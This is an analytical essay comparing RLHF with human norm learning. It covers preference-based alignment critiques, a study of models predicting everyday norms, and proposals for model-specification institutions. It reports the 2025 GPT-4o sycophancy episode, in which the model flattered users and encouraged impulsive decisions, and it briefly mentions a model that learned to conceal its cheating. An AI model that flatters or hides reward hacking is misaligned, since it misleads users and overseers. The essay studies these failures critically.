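A more serious objection is that raters report what they like, while a norm is a standard that a group shares. Much of the support for this objection comes from *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, in which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise what they call the preferentist approach. This approach treats people as maximisers of their preferences and holds that AI systems should satisfy those preferences, either one person's or everyone's combined. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from values, reasons and norms,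 and revise them as they learn or adapt to what is available. Most training methods nevertheless treat the preferences they collect as fixed and as independent of anyone else's.

The same paper contains the best reply. Raters usually judge how well an answer follows the instructions, or how harmless it is, rather than how much they would enjoy it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements. The kind here is an assistant, so each choice is evidence about a standard for that role, and preferences "merely serve as data" from which a machine can learn the standard. The colleague who frowns at a pan is likewise applying a norm rather than reporting a private taste for clean sinks. On this reading, RLHF is already a method for learning norms, and its developers have described it wrongly.

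The reply works only if raters are asked the right question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that could write copyrighted short stories. Most would say yes, but that doesn't settle whether the model would be acceptable once the writers' claims are also considered. Similarly, a good score for following instructions in one setting doesn't show what would be good for the user over a year.

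Pooling the answers causes a further problem. Suppose eight people in ten like the note that names the culprit, and two object. If each chooses accordingly, the reward model scores that note about 1.4 higher than the discreet one, and training makes the model write it more often. In an office, the two objectors might prevail. If each frowns at 15% of such notes and the other eight say nothing, the newcomer can expect 0.3 frowns per note, a loss of 1.5 at the earlier values, which outweighs a gain of 1. Sanctions allow a few people who care to set a limit, whereas pooled choices mostly count heads. (With more than two options, pooling amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every alternative ranked below it.)

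Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a model will almost certainly cause harm if most of its raters are insensitive to some form of discrimination. *Position* (2026) likewise criticises RLHF for averaging away contested judgements. Developers could instead recruit the people most affected by a harm, or give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would ultimately like everyone with a stake in an AI system to negotiate its standards. People can't negotiate over every answer, so *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes less demanding ways to approximate what they would agree on.

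Norms aren't automatically a better target, since they can encode exclusion or domination, as *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) points out. But feedback and sanctions share this weakness.

### Norms that models already know

The newcomer has used a few kitchens, whereas a language model has learned from an enormous amount of text about how people behave and what others think of it. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such models predict ordinary norms. The researchers combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. In an earlier survey, 555 Americans had each rated 50 of these from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked four models to predict the average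 rating for each scenario, then compared each model's error with how far each participant's own ratings were from the average.

| Model, in Strimling and colleagues | Average error in points | Participants with a larger error | The same, if the model also had to use whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
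| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because participants could give only whole numbers. Even so, the models were predicting the consensus, while the people were giving their own ratings. Strimling and colleagues argue that someone who rates a behaviour is estimating a shared standard, which is partly true. But a participant who sees nothing wrong with kissing at the movies might say so while knowing that other people mind. To find out whether models understand the consensus better than people do, researchers would have to ask people to predict it too. The study also covers only American norms.

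People rated reading in class 7.9 on average, but Claude Sonnet 4 predicted about 2.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 3.0. All four models judged mumbling at the movies too harshly, perhaps because they didn't account for mumbling being the considerate way to talk there. When one model misjudged a scenario, the others tended to err in the same direction, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.60. A developer who uses one model to check another's predictions about norms could therefore miss the errors they share.

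Strimling and colleagues conclude that a system can learn unwritten norms from text alone, but their experiment can't establish this because they tested finished products. OpenAI, for instance, trains its models first on text, then on examples of ideal answers, and then with reinforcement learning. Text is very probably the main source, since raters are unlikely to have judged belching in an elevator, but confirming this would require testing the same model before and after feedback.

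If models already know most everyday norms, feedback may mainly select among them. The arithmetic of RLHF also suggests this. In the earlier example, feedback with a score gap of 2 and a β of 0.5 raised the share of friendly notes from 10% to 86%. If the starting model had written them once in a million attempts, the same feedback would have raised the rate to only about one in 18,000. Raters would also have been unlikely to see such a note, so they could not have approved it. Feedback can therefore make a known norm dominant much more easily than it can introduce an arbitrary new one, such as the rule about "gramblix" in the debate experiment.

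This limits the comparison but doesn't invalidate it. RLHF is a poor model of how a toddler learns from scratch that people expect things of each other. It is closer to how an adult learns the norms of a new workplace, although the adult can learn an arbitrary office custom from one colleague's explanation, without first discovering it by accident.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

A model can know a norm and still not follow it. An update that OpenAI released in April 2025 made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

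OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

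The warnings before the release were weak. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

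An example with invented numbers shows how a modest change in the mix of signals could have such a large effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a candid one, while user ratings score it 1.5 points above. The flattering answer then scores 0.5 points lower overall if ratings make up 20% of the total, but 0.25 points higher if they make up 50%. It scores higher than the candid answer whenever ratings make up more than 40%.

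How much this matters depends on how strongly training optimises for the ratings. If the starting model flatters in 10% of its answers, a score advantage of 0.25 for flattery raises that to about 12% when β is 1, which a tester might not notice, and to about 58% when β is 0.1. Strong optimisation can turn a slight bias in people's ratings into the model's usual behaviour, much as a penalty on written reasoning taught another model to conceal its cheating.

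People become flatterers too, as a defender of the comparison can fairly point out. If the manager smiles whenever the newcomer praises his ideas, she may well praise them more. But she gets only a few smiles a week, and her colleagues can see what she is doing. Most of them will find it irritating, and somebody may tease her for it. In a private chat, only the person being flattered rates the flattery. OpenAI's expert testers were the closest equivalent to these irritated colleagues, and the company overruled them.

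Outside criticism did have an effect, though not through the ratings. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days of the release, OpenAI thanked the people who spoke up. The company said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, test for sycophancy before releases, and let testers' doubts block a release even when the metrics are good. These measures should catch more errors of this kind, but some will remain in the signal, and training will reinforce them.

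### Rules in writing

GPT-4o was sycophantic even though OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI says it starts from the principles in this document and uses signals such as thumbs-up ratings to teach its models how to apply them. The model is therefore more like an employee who learns from a written handbook as well as from her colleagues' disapproval.

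To the extent that a handbook covers a norm, the norm is written, and learning it is closer to following instructions. But the flattery episode shows that a written rule may achieve little when rewards favor the opposite behavior. A newcomer who sees a "Wash your pans" sign above a sink full of dirty pans learns mostly that people ignore the sign. On the enforcement view, GPT-4o learned the norm that training enforced.

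Writers who agree that preferences are the wrong target disagree about written principles. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard constitutional AI as a step in the right direction. This method trains a model on its own answers after it has criticised and revised them according to a list of principles, so developers at least have to state the standard they are aiming for. Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, thinks that a constitution makes little sense without institutions to interpret it. A phrase such as "due process" is general so that it can last, and people know what it requires only because courts have procedures for settling disputes about it.

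Hadfield gives the example of a rule that it is bad to draw only white men. An image generator that has absorbed this rule may apply it to a request for German soldiers in 1943. A human illustrator would either have a good reason to do so or ask what the picture was for. (Someone who wants an accurate history book and someone who is staging an unconventional musical need different pictures.)

Developers arguably do some of a court's work already when they revise their documents and decide hard cases, but they appoint themselves to do it. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell propose "Model Specification Institutions", whose members would be selected through democratic procedures, much as juries are selected under rules set by law. These institutions would maintain a written specification, publish examples and reward models based on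 it, and answer AI agents' questions about unclear cases as they arise.

### Norms that change

Hadfield's deeper objection, that norms keep changing, applies to both preferences and constitutions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the norms about wearing masks changed repeatedly. After the talk, someone suggested that each person must have a model of the current norms, which RLHF could extract. Hadfield agreed, but said people keep updating these models. An AI system therefore has to keep observing people rather than rely on what they thought last year.

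*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly describes deployed models as optimising against "a static snapshot of preferences". Lambert and colleagues trace the assumption that preferences are fixed to control engineering, where the reward for a given action in a given state stays the same. People's preferences change while a model is learning them, unlike the target a robot arm learns to reach.

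Developers do retrain their models. By the time of the flattery episode, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Updates that frequent can keep up with norms that change over years, but not over weeks. Retraining also doesn't help a model that works for two offices with opposite customs on the same day.

The best reply is that a fixed rule can refer to something that changes. "Wear a mask where people expect it" would have remained good advice throughout the pandemic, but an agent following it would still need a way to observe what the people around it expect. Hadfield's argument therefore succeeds against storing a fixed list of approved behaviour, but not against giving a model a fixed goal. Hadfield's own proposal does the latter, since it would build agents with a lasting ability to work out changing norms.

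Models may also change the norms they are supposed to follow. A newcomer influences her colleagues too, but she is one person among forty, while ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If a chatbot tells that many people that their drafts are brilliant, they may come to expect it and give lower ratings to candid answers, which would train the next version to flatter more. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through interaction. A developer who checks only whether a system satisfies users' expressed preferences therefore can't tell whether it respected their wishes or shaped them.

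### Sanctions the learner never sees

In ordinary RLHF, the score used to train the language model doesn't record who objected or why. On the reward view, this hardly matters, because a penalty can change behavior even if nobody understands it. On the other views, the score leaves out most of what a sanction could teach. The model can't discount a rater with a grudge, get an explanation of a rejection, or take into account that nobody objected when another model did the same thing.

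Models get some of this information from their training text, which is full of people criticising each other and explaining why. Developers could also keep more of the information that RLHF discards by recording who made each choice and why. The method that reuses a user's next message as guidance already keeps some of it.

A model can also learn from sanctions during a conversation, where it can see who is objecting and read any reasons they give. In principle, this removes the difference between human feedback and sanctions, but the café and debate experiments showed that models trained with current techniques are poor at learning this way. Wynn and colleagues argue that RLHF and constitutional AI don't teach this skill, because both align a model with individuals, or with a combination of individuals, rather than with how a group behaves.

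Whatever a model learns in a conversation also disappears afterwards unless the system stores it. Chatbots increasingly have a memory, but a memory of one user mostly records that user's wishes, just as the newcomer would mostly learn what pleased the manager if she remembered only the manager's smiles. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

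### A learner with no standing

If the newcomer keeps annoying her colleagues, they may stop helping her or inviting her to lunch. A chatbot doesn't face these losses, and it isn't a member of the group whose norms it learns.

A model's lack of concern for its standing makes little difference during training, because a training penalty changes the model directly. A frown, by contrast, influences a person only if she cares about her standing. This lack matters after training, when the model has only the habits it acquired and no continuing reason to keep up with the group's norms.

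Developers could give AI agents something like standing. The agents in the debate experiment already lost access to useful replies when they broke a norm. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a hypothetical agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer, and a supplier that offers to send money to the agent's own account in return for a contract. If agents had lasting identities and public records, an agent known to take bribes would find it harder to get later deals. For this to work, registries would have to stop its operator from discarding the bad record by launching an identical copy under a new name.

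Hadfield expects that societies may eventually let people sue an agent directly, as they can sue a company without tracing its owners. This kind of legal personhood would only mean that the agent could own assets and lose them, not that it was conscious or deserved moral concern.

A full member of a group also enforces its norms. The essay calls for AI agents to do so by, for instance, refusing to deal with firms that flout the law. If agents took over most purchasing and ignored violations, firms would have less reason to obey the law. But an agent would have to judge which norms are worth enforcing. If a supplier's salesperson sends emails that insult a racial group, one community may expect the agent to buy elsewhere, while another may think the agent should disregard a salesperson's opinions. Hadfield wants AI systems to align with human institutions first, and thinks people should decide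 separately whether AI systems should also help shape those institutions.

### Which differences matter most

The differences are listed here from most to least important for the comparison.

| Difference | Change of method that would reduce it | What would probably remain |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't see the sanctions, or later changes in norms | Keep raters' identities and reasons; let the model learn from reactions during use | Models' present weakness at inferring norms from reactions |
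| Training exploits errors in the signal | Combine signals, push less hard, let independent testers block a release | Errors that nobody has thought to test for |
| The model has no standing and seldom enforces | Lasting identities, public records, limited powers to refuse | A political question about how much enforcement to delegate |
| Raters' preferences replace a shared standard | Ask about acceptability, and choose raters by who is affected | Disagreement about the standard itself |
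| The model already knows most common norms | None needed for familiar norms; demonstrations for new ones | Much more prior knowledge than a child has |
| Developers write rules down | None needed | Conflicts between the document and the rewards |
| Feedback is solicited and comparative | Use spontaneous reactions and allow raters to reject every option | Very little |

The top row matters most because the message, evidence and enforcement views all describe a learner who can examine a sanction and compare it with what happens to other people. In ordinary RLHF, the language model can't do either. Better methods could change this, but only if models also become better at using the information they receive.

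Optimisation comes next because no method removes it entirely. Developers can improve the feedback signal and optimise the model less strongly, but without any optimisation the model learns nothing from the feedback. People also learn from flawed signals, but seldom as intensely as a model learns from its scores.

How much standing and enforcement matter to the comparison depends on which view of norms is right. Someone who holds the reward view could leave them out, since a penalty can train a learner that belongs to no group. They matter most on the enforcement view, under which a model that never helps to sustain a norm has learned only half of it.
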